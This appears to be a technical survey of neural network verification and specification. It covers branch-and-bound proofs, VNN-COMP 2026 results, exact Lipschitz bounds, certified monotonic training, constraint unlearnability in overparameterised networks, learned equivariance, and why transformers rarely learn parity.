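1. The first unit outputs at most 1 and the second at least 0, so f ≤ 1. This is too high to prove the requirement.
2. On this region, max(0, x) never exceeds the straight line (x + 1)/2. Replacing the first unit with this line gives an upper bound that is largest at x = ½, where it equals 0.75. This is still too high.
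3. Split on the second unit. If it is off, then x ≤ ½ and f = max(0, x) ≤ ½. If it is on, then x ≥ ½, so the first unit is on too, and f = x − 2(x − ½) = 1 − x ≤ ½.

In both branches, f stays below 0.6, so checking two branches instead of four patterns proves the requirement. In the second branch, bounding the two units separately would again give only f ≤ 1, so good verifiers track linear expressions such as 1 − x.

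If the requirement is f(x) ≤ 0.4, step 3 doesn't prove it. Splitting the first branch again gives f(x) = x for x between 0 and ½, which reaches 0.5 at x = ½. The verifier reports x = ½ as a counterexample, which anyone can confirm by running the network.

A program that stops after step 2 is a sound verifier because it never wrongly reports that the requirement holds. But it is incomplete, because it returns "unknown" for the limit of 0.6. Branch and bound is also complete, given exact arithmetic and enough time, because it can keep splitting until every unit is decided. In practice, users set a time limit, and the verifier may reach it without an answer.

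### Why the worst case is hard

*Reachability* is the question of whether some allowed input produces an output in a given set. If the set consists of the forbidden outputs, a "yes" answer means the network violates the specification. Katz, Barrett and colleagues, who built the verifier Reluplex, argued in 2017 that this question is NP-complete for ReLU networks. In *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), Sälzer and Lange found and repaired gaps in both halves of the proof.

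A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has short evidence that a program can check quickly. Katz and colleagues used the network's input as this evidence, but did not show that it can always be written with few enough digits. Sälzer and Lange use the pattern of which ReLU units are on and which are off. Given that pattern, linear programming can check in polynomial time whether a suitable input exists. Their argument also shows that the whole problem takes only polynomial time if the number of ReLU units is bounded.

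For the other half, they translate logic puzzles into networks. A puzzle has n yes/no variables and m clauses, such as "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃". The network takes inputs between 0 and 1 and computes

|x₁ − ½| + … + |xₙ − ½| − (one penalty for each clause)

Each absolute value takes two ReLU units and reaches ½ only when its input is 0 or 1. The penalty for the example clause is max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂ − (1 − x₃)), which is 0 if the clause is true and 1 if it is false. The output can therefore reach n/2 exactly when some assignment satisfies every clause. This makes the problem NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. Sälzer and Lange prove that it stays hard when weights and biases can take only three values: zero, one positive number and one negative number.

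Requirements on pairs of inputs, such as monotonicity, are no easier to check than requirements on single inputs. Wurm shows that proving a trained ReLU network monotone is co-NP-complete, like proving bounds on its output. (Co-NP is the counterpart of NP for proving that no violation exists.) These are worst-case results, and many networks people want to check are much easier to check.

### What verifiers can now settle

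The annual VNN-COMP competition gives verifiers a set of trained networks, each with a property and a time limit. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on 13 tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses branch and bound with linear bounds and runs on graphics processors. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Some of its results were:

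| Networks | Property | Parameters | Settled | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | rules for the advice given over ranges of flight states | 13,000 | 186 of 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Sentence classifiers | positive class throughout a box containing paraphrases | 4,000 | 1,080 of 1,080 | 418 | 662 |
| Safety certificates for controllers | two conditions at every state in a bounded space | 1,000 to 4,000 | 12 of 12 | 6 | 6 |
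| VGG16 (image classifier) | same class after small pixel changes | 138 million | 18 of 18 | 18 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 residual networks | same class after small pixel changes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 | 127 | 33 |
| Vision transformers | same class after small pixel changes | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 | 123 | 0 |

The ACAS Xu questions originally took between seconds and days to answer, and some runs never finished. Three tools now answer every question within 116 seconds.

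The number of parameters is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to check. The VGG16 network is about 2,000 times larger than the transformers, but the tool settled every question about it. Some of those questions allow only a single pixel to change, which probably leaves most units fixed. One benchmark, Relusplitter, makes questions harder by rewriting a network so that it computes the same function with more undecided units. Attention also makes transformers harder to check because it multiplies quantities that both depend on the input.

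A lower-ranked tool, ACT, received credit for all 200 transformer questions, but this is weak evidence that they are solved. The benchmark's designers had removed most questions with counterexamples, so a tool that wrongly answered "holds" would probably lose no points. ACT also settled only 49 of the 200 questions about CIFAR-100 networks and gave ten incorrect results elsewhere.

The competition's new specification format can express properties that compare a network's outputs on two inputs, such as monotonicity. On 50 monotonicity questions about ACAS Xu networks, four tools found a counterexample every time. The organisers have not yet described how the proposers chose these questions, so the result does not show how often trained networks in general break monotonicity.

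Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one result that the organisers counted as incorrect. α,β-CROWN had one, and NeuralSAT, in fourth place, had 94. So a proof that an algorithm is sound doesn't guarantee that a program implementing it is. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second, settling 3,108 questions with no incorrect results. A user can check a counterexample by running the network, but there is no such simple test for a "holds" verdict. Ladner and colleagues want to eventually require tools to produce proofs of these verdicts.

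### Computing the exact slope limit

Branch and bound can also measure a network's steepest slope. The usual certificate, the product of the layers' norms, is fast to compute but often far too high. Splittgerber (2026), in *ExLipBaB*, computes the smallest valid limit exactly, for ReLU, GroupSort and every other continuous piecewise linear activation. On each linear piece, the network has a fixed slope, or a matrix of slopes if it has several inputs or outputs. The exact limit is the largest norm among the pieces. ExLipBaB finds it as follows:

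1. Find the units that are undecided over the region. An undecided ReLU has a slope of 0 or 1, so the program treats it as a range from 0 to 1. Multiplying these ranges through the layers gives an upper bound.
2. Split the branch with the highest upper bound on its first undecided unit.
3. When a branch has no undecided units left, compute its slope exactly. This gives a lower bound on the answer.
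4. Discard every branch that can't exceed the best lower bound, and stop when none remain.

For the two-unit network f, now over all real x, the matrix norms are √2 and √5, and their product is about 3.16. Step 1 gives slopes between −2 and 1, so the first upper bound on the absolute slope is 2. Splitting on the first unit gives a slope of exactly 0 for x ≤ 0 and slopes between −1 and 1 for x ≥ 0. Splitting on the second unit then gives slopes of exactly 1 and −1 within x ≥ 0. The exact limit on the absolute slope is therefore 1, less than a third of the product.

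Splittgerber trained networks on data from |x|, without any limit on their weights, from 20 random starting points. The mean results were:

| Activation | Product of layer norms | LipSDP, a slower estimate | Exact limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3.12 | 1.62 | 1.15 |
| GroupSort | 1.62 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

ReLU networks with norm limits on every layer cannot compute |x| exactly, but ordinary training produced ReLU networks that fit |x| reasonably well and exceeded the slope limit by only 15% on average. A trained network can therefore come close to a specification that the standard sound design excludes, but the easily computed certificate, the product of the layer norms, is too loose to show this. At the mean values, dividing the output by the network's exact maximum slope would leave roughly 0.87|x|, while dividing by the product of norms would leave 0.32|x|.

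The exact calculation took about 0.03 seconds for these tiny networks, but the running time grows quickly with network size. Splittgerber also trained ReLU networks to predict wine quality from 11 measurements. With two hidden layers of 12 units, the calculation took 37 seconds. With two layers of 24, it had not finished after 12 hours, although a GroupSort network of the same shape took about six minutes. If the program stops early, it still returns valid upper and lower bounds.

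Computing the exact value can also reveal a faulty estimate. LipSDP should give an upper bound, but on the smaller wine network one version returned 1.30, while the exact value was 1.74. Splittgerber reports that this version had converged to an implausible value. A designer who relied on it would have certified a limit that the network exceeds.

### What a verdict covers

A "holds" verdict covers one setting of the weights, one input region and one property. For the two-unit network, the proof shows that f(x) ≤ 0.6 for x between −1 and 1.

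- **Weights:** if retraining changes the −2 in f to −0.5, then f(1) = 0.75 and the requirement fails. Training on new data therefore voids the verdict, and someone has to run the check again.
- **Region:** f(x) ≥ −0.5 also holds for x between −1 and 1, but f(2) = −1. For an image classifier, the region is usually a small box around one picture, so the verdict doesn't cover other pictures.
- **Property:** the proof does not show that f is monotone, and in fact f falls once x exceeds ½.

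Wurm proves that verification becomes ∃R-complete, even for networks without ReLUs, if every weight may vary within a tiny range to allow for small faults in the stored values.

Rounding can also make a violation very close to the limit appear on one system and not on another. VNN-COMP runs every reported counterexample in one fixed software environment. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool gets its points, but the result can't overturn another tool's proof.

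*Certified Comparative Statics for Conservation-Law Equilibrium Layers* (November 2026) presents a layer that is monotone at every parameter setting. It contrasts this guarantee with verification after training, which "certifies one parameter setting at a time".

A verdict also gives no information about completeness, because neither answer shows which other permitted functions the architecture can compute. But checking after training lets the designer use an unrestricted architecture, which excludes fewer permitted functions.

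### Certification during training

A designer can also make the check part of training and continue until the network passes. Liu, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*, did this for monotonicity with a loop of two steps:

1. Train the network with a penalty for negative slopes at 1,024 random inputs, drawn afresh at each training step.
2. Compute the smallest slope over the whole input region. If it is at least 0, stop. Otherwise multiply the weight of the penalty by ten and train again.

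The penalty alone is a soft constraint, and the second step guarantees that the final network satisfies it. With one hidden layer, the slope is a sum over the units that are on, so its minimum can be found with a *mixed-integer program*, which combines linear conditions with variables that must be 0 or 1. For the two-unit network, the slope is s₁ − 2s₂, where each s is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. Setting s₁ = 0 and s₂ = 1 would give −2, but no x turns on only the second unit. The true minimum is −1, so the network fails the check and training continues.

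Checking a few inputs would be less reliable than using the solver. In one example, a network trained with the penalty predicted whether a person would reoffend, and the prediction was supposed to rise with four features of the criminal record. Varying each feature separately for one person showed no violation, but the solver found one when several features changed together.

Liu and colleagues found that the penalty always left the smallest slope slightly below zero, so they added a small constant b > 0. Their published formula, max(b, −slope)², has the wrong effect because it tolerates slopes down to −b. Using max(0, b − slope)² would create a margin by penalizing any slope below b.

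The check took less than four seconds for 100 hidden units, but according to the paper, an exact solution is impractical with around 1,000 on-off variables. For deeper networks, the method checks two layers at a time and requires each pair to be monotone. This guarantees that the whole network is monotone, but it can reject a monotone network that contains a non-monotone pair.

On the reoffending data, the certified network was 68.8% accurate, compared with 67.3% for a network of the same size with non-negative weights. On the loan default data, the accuracies were 65.2% and 65.1%, so the benefit depends on the task. The method also allows functions that a rule about the signs of weights would exclude. In one certified network, 42,972 of the 100,000 paths from the monotone inputs to the output had a negative product of weights.

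For image classifiers, *certified training* likewise aims to produce networks that a verifier can prove robust. Ladner and colleagues report results for six such networks. One classified 83.5% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved that for 66.0% of the images, no change of up to 2/255 per pixel would cause a misclassification. The verifier could not decide another 6.6% within 1,000 seconds. A wider version was more accurate, at 85.4%, but the proved share fell to 60.3% and the undecided share rose to 14.3%. Higher accuracy can therefore come with guarantees for fewer images, partly because the verifier runs out of time more often.

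Recent work uses monotonicity to reduce the computation needed for the check. A monotone function reaches its lowest and highest values over a box at two opposite corners, so two evaluations are enough to bound it there. *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (2026) uses a related property that also allows the output to fall as some inputs rise.

*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) removes the separate verifier. It trains monotone networks as *barrier certificates*, functions that prove a system can't move from its starting states into unsafe ones. The training loss measures how far the network is from meeting the conditions for this proof. If the loss reaches exactly zero, the system is safe, but if training stalls at any positive loss, there is no certificate.

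## What training data can and cannot establish

A training example tests a network at one input, while a specification covers every input in its domain. The NAND unit, for example, fitted both of its examples and broke monotonicity elsewhere. Larger networks often have more weights than the data can determine, so the data constrains their behavior on other inputs even less. In a complete family, some setting of the weights computes each permitted function, but training may never find that setting.

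### Weights that the examples leave free

Suppose a network predicts the flows f₁ and f₂ towards a junction of two pipes. Fluid cannot accumulate at the junction, so the specification is f₁(x) + f₂(x) = 0 for every input x between −1 and 1. The architecture is a pair of straight lines, f₁ = a₁ + b₁x and f₂ = a₂ + b₂x, and the only training example has flows of 1 and −1 at x = 0.

The network fits this example whenever a₁ = 1 and a₂ = −1, whatever b₁ and b₂ are. The two outputs then add up to (b₁ + b₂)x, which is 0 for every x only if b₂ = −b₁. The pairs that satisfy this condition form a line in the plane of all pairs (b₁, b₂). A line has no area, so it has *measure zero* in the plane, and a point drawn at random from the plane has probability 0 of lying on it.

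*Gradient descent*, the standard training method, repeatedly moves each weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error. At x = 0 the slopes b₁ and b₂ have no effect on the output, so gradient descent never changes them. If they start at 0.3 and −0.1, the trained network fits its data perfectly but violates the specification by 0.2 at x = 1.

A second correct example, at x = 1, would determine all four weights, and the specification would then hold everywhere. When the number of weights is small and fixed, more data can therefore establish whether the specification holds everywhere, but it can't when the network has more weights than it needs to fit all the data.

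In 2020 D'Amour and colleagues named this problem *underspecification*. They trained networks on the same data with the same procedure, changing only the random starting weights. The networks were about equally accurate on new data from the same source, but they behaved differently under new conditions, such as corrupted photographs or medical images from another type of camera.

In a simple epidemic model, infections initially grow at the transmission rate minus the recovery rate, so early case counts determine only the difference between the two. A transmission rate of 0.3 per day and a recovery rate of 0.1 fit those counts as well as rates of 0.5 and 0.3. But under the first pair, 94% of the population eventually catches the disease, compared with 68% under the second.

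### The constraint unlearnability theorem

*Constraint Unlearnability in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (July 2026) extends the picture of a line in a plane to large networks. Its theorem concerns activations that are *real-analytic*, meaning that they equal a power series near every point. Sigmoid and GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, are real-analytic, but ReLU is not because it has a corner. The constraint must be an equation on the output at each input separately, g(f(x)) = 0 for every x, where g is also real-analytic. For the junction, g(y) = y₁ + y₂.

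Let M be the set of all weight settings that fit the m training examples exactly. For a network with p weights and one output, M is generally a smooth surface of dimension p − m. The theorem assumes that

- the network has spare weights (p > m + 1)
- the architecture doesn't already guarantee the constraint
- M is connected, so it consists of one piece

It concludes that the settings in M that satisfy the constraint at every input have measure zero within M.

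The proof uses the *identity theorem* twice. The theorem is that a real-analytic function on a connected region is zero either everywhere or only on a set of measure zero.

1. Fix the weights and vary the input. The network then either satisfies the constraint at every input or violates it at almost every input. It can't obey in half of the region and disobey in the other half.
2. Fix an input x₀ outside the training set and vary the weights within M. Because the network has spare weights, some setting fits all the examples and also gives a forbidden output at x₀. The violation at x₀ is therefore not zero throughout M, so it is zero only on a part of M with measure zero. Any setting that obeys everywhere also obeys at x₀, so it lies in that part.

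The paper states the theorem for a single output, which is narrower than the theorem's title suggests. The result is nearly trivial in this case because the solutions of g(y) = 0 are isolated numbers, so a continuous f that satisfies the constraint must be constant. With several outputs, equations like y₁ + y₂ = 0 permit many functions, and the paper extends the result to this case in a remark.

Inequalities are different. If a trained network stays below 0.9 on a closed, bounded region, it stays below 1 there after any sufficiently small change to its weights. The weight settings that satisfy "at most 1" can therefore fill a positive share of M, and training may well end at one of them. The paper's conclusion lists built-in non-negativity among the "mathematical necessities" for exact satisfaction, but the theorem doesn't apply to non-negativity, which is an inequality.

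The paper leaves the case of ReLU networks open, but the statement can't carry over to them unchanged. Suppose every training label is the same permitted vector y. A network with one hidden layer fits these labels if its output bias is y and all its hidden units are off throughout the region. The units stay off when the hidden weights change slightly, so these settings fill a positive share of M, and every network with these settings outputs y throughout the region.

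Two of the assumptions, that M is connected and that it is smooth, are also hard to check. If M has several pieces, the identity theorem applies to each piece separately, so a whole piece could satisfy the constraint. The paper cites work that constructs data sets for which M is disconnected. M is a smooth surface for almost every set of labels, but the labels that obey an equation have measure zero among all possible labels, so "almost every" might exclude exactly the data sets in question.

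### Does gradient descent avoid the good weights?

As a corollary, the paper shows that if the starting weights come from a continuous random distribution and gradient descent converges to M, then with probability 1 the trained network violates the constraint at almost every input.

*Non-Singularity of the Gradient Descent Map for Neural Networks* (Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar, 2025) proves that, for almost every step size, a gradient step can't carry a set of weight settings with positive volume into a set with zero volume. After any finite number of steps, the probability that the weights are exactly at a constraint-satisfying setting in M is therefore 0.

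That much is correct, but M also has measure zero among all weight settings. By the same reasoning, the weights are never exactly in M after finitely many steps, but the corollary assumes that they converge to M. The argument therefore doesn't determine the limit. As a simpler example, with the loss ½θ² and step size 0.1, each step multiplies θ by 0.9, so θ never reaches 0 from a nonzero start, but its limit is 0.

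To pass to the limit, the paper cites the theory of saddle points, where the loss is flat but not at a minimum. That theory relies on the fact that a saddle repels almost every nearby parameter setting. The same step does not work for stable minima because they attract nearby settings, as Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar note from earlier work.

The corollary's conclusion may still be true for another reason. In the junction example, b₁ + b₂ stays constant during training, so training ends at a network that obeys the constraint only if it started with b₂ = −b₁. A general proof would have to show that nearby starting points lead to different points of M instead of collecting on the small part that obeys the constraint.

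Even if the conclusion holds, it doesn't show how large the violation is. If the starting slopes were a thousand times smaller, the junction network would be wrong by 0.0002 at x = 1 instead of 0.2. The paper describes approximate satisfaction as a separate question.

### A start from which training keeps the constraint

A designer can make gradient descent preserve a linear constraint on a network's outputs exactly by starting the last layer's weights and biases at zero and initializing the hidden layers as usual. This holds for any network whose last layer is linear, f(x) = V h(x), where h(x) lists the values of the last hidden layer and a constant 1, so that V includes the biases and starts at zero. The constraint is c·f(x) = 0 for a fixed vector c, which is (1, 1) for the junction. Every training label must satisfy c·yᵢ = 0, and the loss is half the sum of the squared errors.

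1. Let u = cᵀV. Then c·f(x) = u·h(x), and u = 0 at the start.
2. A gradient step of size η changes V by −η Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ) h(xᵢ)ᵀ.
3. Multiplying by cᵀ shows that u changes by −η Σ (c·f(xᵢ) − c·yᵢ) h(xᵢ)ᵀ.
4. Here c·yᵢ = 0 because the labels obey the constraint, and c·f(xᵢ) = 0 because u = 0. So u stays at 0.

The same holds at every later step. Since c·f(x) = u·h(x), the constraint holds at all inputs, including those far from the data, however much the hidden layers change. (The hidden layers stay still during the first step, because V = 0 cuts them off from the output, and can start to learn at the second.)

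This doesn't contradict the theorem. The settings with u = 0 have measure zero within M when the network has spare weights, but training starts at one of these settings and stays within the set. The corollary doesn't apply because a last layer set to zero isn't drawn from a continuous distribution.

The argument also works for c·y = 1. If three outputs should add up to 1, the designer initializes the three last-layer biases to ⅓ each and the other last-layer weights to 0. The outputs then add up to 1 for every input, even without softmax, although some may be negative.

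Random batches of examples don't affect the proof, because each batch satisfies step 4 by itself. Other common changes do:

- **A different training method.** Adam, a popular alternative to plain gradient descent, rescales the step for each weight separately. Suppose three outputs must add up to 0 and the gradients for their biases are 2, −1 and −1. Adam's first step has the same size for each, in the proportions 1, −1 and −1. These add up to −1, so the constraint fails at once.
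- **A wrong label.** Suppose one label has c·yⱼ = e instead of 0. After the first step, the violation at input x is ηe·h(xⱼ)·h(x). With ReLU units no entry of h is negative and one entry is 1, so the violation is at least η|e| in size at every input. If the network later fits all the labels exactly, its violation at xⱼ is e.

*Weight decay*, which shrinks every weight by a fixed fraction at each step, helps enforce the constraint c·y = 0 because it drives u towards 0 from any start, provided the step size is small enough. In the junction example, a shrinkage of 1% per step reduces b₁ + b₂ from 0.2 to about 0.0013 after 500 steps. The network then no longer fits its labels exactly, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

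Subtracting (c·f)c/‖c‖² from the output is safer than relying on the zero start, because it works with any starting weights, training method or labels. This is HardNet's correction for one equation, and it adds almost no computation. The zero start is more useful as an explanation. If an unconstrained network satisfies a linear equation far from its training data, the starting weights may be the reason, and retraining it with Adam or with noisier labels could destroy the property.

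### How close training comes

*Exact Fixed-Point Constraints in Neural-ODEs* (Pacifico, Fanelli and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a trained network still differs from a set of known equations. The networks predict the rate of change of a system's state. The test system was a standard model of competing species with four equilibria, states at which the rate of change is zero. The paper compares three networks: one trained only on data, one with a penalty for nonzero rates at the equilibria, and one built so that its predicted rate is exactly zero at all four.

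The construction adjusts the output matrix. Let S hold the hidden values at the prescribed points, one column for each point, and let Y hold the required outputs. For any freely trained matrix W, the network uses

A = W + (Y − WS)S⁺

where S⁺ is the pseudoinverse of S. If the columns of S are linearly independent, S⁺S is the identity, so AS = Y and the outputs are correct at those points. Pacifico and colleagues also prove approximate completeness: networks of this form can approximate every continuous function that takes the prescribed values.

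The constrained network met the conditions up to rounding error, and its test error was up to five times lower than that of the network trained on data alone. The penalty reduced the violation at the equilibria, but it made the network less accurate and left a violation at least ten times that of the constrained network. More data did not close the gap, because the test error of the two networks without hard constraints stopped falling at small data sets, while that of the constrained network kept falling over a wider range. In HardNet's experiment with full training data, the constraint gave no such advantage in accuracy, so the benefit depends on how much the constraint adds to the data.

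Data can establish that a model meets some requirements on averages, such as a false-alarm rate of at most 5%. In *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes*, Rahimi, Pougkakiotis and Kalogerias (2026) study training that attaches an adjustable penalty to each requirement. For a class of kernel methods, which are simpler to analyse than neural networks, they prove that with enough examples the trained model is, with high probability, close to optimal and close to meeting the requirements. In some problems a fixed shortfall can remain, and they give a formula for it.

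There is a proof that no single sample size is enough for every source of data, so a designer can't tell from the number of examples alone whether the guarantee applies. A requirement on an average also permits exceptions. For example, a network can meet it and still violate a safety limit on one input in 10,000.

### Symmetry learned from examples

Data augmentation usually makes a network only approximately equivariant. *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles* (Gerken and Kessel, 2024) proves an exact result for ensembles, which average the outputs of networks trained from different random starts. If the training data contain every transformed copy of each example, an ensemble of infinitely wide networks is exactly equivariant, even though the individual networks are not. This holds at every stage of training and for every input, including inputs unlike the training data.

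Suppose a specification requires an ordinary network with two inputs to be invariant under swapping them. Each set of random starting weights is as likely as the same set with the weights on x₁ and x₂ swapped. If the data contain every example in both orders, then whenever training from one set produces the network N(x₁, x₂), training from the other produces N(x₂, x₁). Averaging over all starting weights therefore gives a symmetric function, just as averaging one network over both input orders does.

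*Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (2024) proves this result for networks of finite width and for training on randomly chosen transformed copies of the data. The distribution of initial weights must have the symmetry, as the usual Gaussian distribution does, and the architecture must meet a further condition that often holds.

The proof concerns the average over all possible initializations, while a real ensemble contains only a few networks. If each member's symmetry error were about 0.1 and the errors were independent, averaging a hundred members would reduce the error to about 0.01. Continuous symmetries such as rotation add another error, because no data set contains every rotated copy. Gerken and Kessel found a high degree of symmetry even with few members in experiments that included images of clothing and of tissue slices. But for a small symmetry group,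 averaging one network over all transformations gives exact symmetry with only one training run. Ensembles make more sense for large groups, or when the designer already needs several networks to estimate uncertainty.

Single networks can also appear to have learned a symmetry when they have learned something weaker. *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying* (Moskalev et al., 2023) studies this with rotations and shifts of the input, tests networks under changes in the input distribution, and concludes that training on data does not produce the genuine invariance that shared weights give. Reducing the measured symmetry error made the networks less sensitive to every change in the input, not only to the intended transformations. Similarly, multiplying any network's output by 0.1 cuts the symmetry error to a tenth without teaching the network anything about symmetry. A reviewer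 should therefore compare the symmetry error with the network's response to changes that ought to matter.

Large comparisons of built-in and learned symmetry, such as that of Brehmer and colleagues, mostly measured prediction error. They don't settle whether a learned symmetry is accurate enough for a given use, such as a long simulation. Hoyos and colleagues saw a learned symmetry disappear during one such simulation.

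### Functions that transformers can compute but rarely learn

The *parity* of a string of bits is whether the number of 1s is even or odd. For two bits, it is XOR or its complement. Parity is the best-studied example of a function that networks in a family can represent but seldom learn through training.

*Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) shows which transformers can compute parity for strings of every length. One layer is never enough. Earlier constructions needed only two layers but relied on impractical features, such as position information that depends on the string's length. The new construction uses four layers with ordinary softmax attention. It assumes exact arithmetic, since the fixed-precision transformers that Li and Cotterell describe can't compute parity at every length.

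The proof for one layer uses *average sensitivity*, the number of bits whose flip changes the output, averaged over all strings. Parity of n bits has average sensitivity n, because flipping any bit changes the output. In a one-layer transformer, each attention head outputs ratios of linear functions of the bits. Kozachinskiy and colleagues use Tarski's quantifier elimination to turn the network's decision into polynomial inequalities of bounded degree. Functions defined by such inequalities have an average sensitivity of at most about √n, ignoring logarithmic factors.

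Average sensitivity also helps explain why training fails even when the network has enough layers. Attention averages over positions, so flipping one of n bits typically changes the average by about 1/n. To compute parity, the network has to amplify this small difference, either with very large weights or with *layer normalisation*, a step that divides each vector by its spread. Dividing by a very small spread amplifies the difference a lot, but then a slight change to the weights also changes the result.

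Hahn and Rofin (2024) prove in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* that when a function's average sensitivity grows in proportion to the input length n, even tiny random changes to the weights of any sufficiently wide transformer that computes it substantially alter the output on long strings. The weight settings that compute the function are therefore isolated, and error rises steeply around them. The theorem does not describe the path that training takes through the space of possible weights.

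The experiments used strings of 4 to 30 bits. In successful runs, the loss rose more steeply around the parity solution as the strings grew longer, while the steepness changed little for less sensitive functions. At 25 bits, the error fell suddenly during training, and the steepness jumped at the same time.

Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, instead study strings on which no single bit flip changes the output. They prove that a transformer with random weights almost surely has many such strings once the strings are long enough. Parity has none, so the parameter settings that compute it at all long lengths have measure zero. This is compatible with the result of Kozachinskiy and colleagues because the two papers use different criteria. Kövér, Butoi and colleagues require the output to exceed a fixed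 margin at every length, while Kozachinskiy and colleagues require only that the right answer be the most probable.

| Function of n bits | Average sensitivity | Strings on which no flip matters | Do transformers learn it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| parity | n | none | rarely, and less often for long strings |
| the first bit | 1 | none | yes, at moderate lengths |
| majority | about √n | almost all 2ⁿ | yes |

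The second row shows why measure zero is not enough to predict what training does. The theorem of Kövér and colleagues rules out the first-bit function as well as parity, but their transformers learned it reliably. They attribute this to the lengths they tested, since the theorem applies only to sufficiently long strings. For a transformer of width 4,096 with 32 layers, the theorem implies that there are about n⁵⁹ strings of length n on which no flip changes the output. Only 2ⁿ such strings exist in total, so this can't hold below 535 bits. The step from random weights to trained ones also rests on an analogy with Bayesian inference rather than a proof, which leaves the same gap as in the unlearnability corollary.

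In October 2026, *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* reported that a four-layer transformer trained on 65,536 examples of eight-bit strings got between 49.7% and 59.1% of its own training examples right, across five different starts. Only 256 such strings exist, so the network had almost certainly seen all of them many times. It failed to fit the data, not to generalise from it, and neither missing data nor the lack of a suitable function in the family explains the failure. Since Hahn and Rofin had successful runs on longer strings, the outcome must also depend on the details of training.

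The same study compared seven theories of what transformers can do with the results of training on 19 tasks. Predictions that a task is hard were much more accurate than predictions that it is easy. This fits the way such predictions are proved, since an "easy" prediction often rests on hand-constructed weights that training might not find, while a proof that no weights can solve a task holds however the model is trained.

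Other recent work suggests further reasons for the difficulty. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) argues that computing the parity of more bits requires larger weights and a function inside the network that oscillates more strongly, and that both should make the loss more sharply curved. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) trained transformers on noisy data whose labels depend on the parity of a few bits. When the data also contained simpler clues, the transformers often failed to minimise the loss on the complex features. The same bias toward simple functions made them good at learning from noisy data.

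Intermediate steps help more than extra examples. If the network writes down the parity of the first bit, then of the first two, and so on, each new answer depends only on the previous answer and one more bit. Hahn and Rofin found that the loss then no longer rises steeply around the solution, even for strings of about 300 bits. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) identifies other tasks whose sensitivity grows in proportion to the input length, including multiplication, finding a median, and deciding whether a path connects two nodes of a graph.

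Feedback on intermediate results can also make a task learnable. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, small transformers failed to learn whether a given edge was present in a graph when they were graded only on the final answer, but succeeded when they were graded on an answer for every edge. So if a complete architecture fails to learn a permitted function, a designer can try changing the training signal before changing the architecture.
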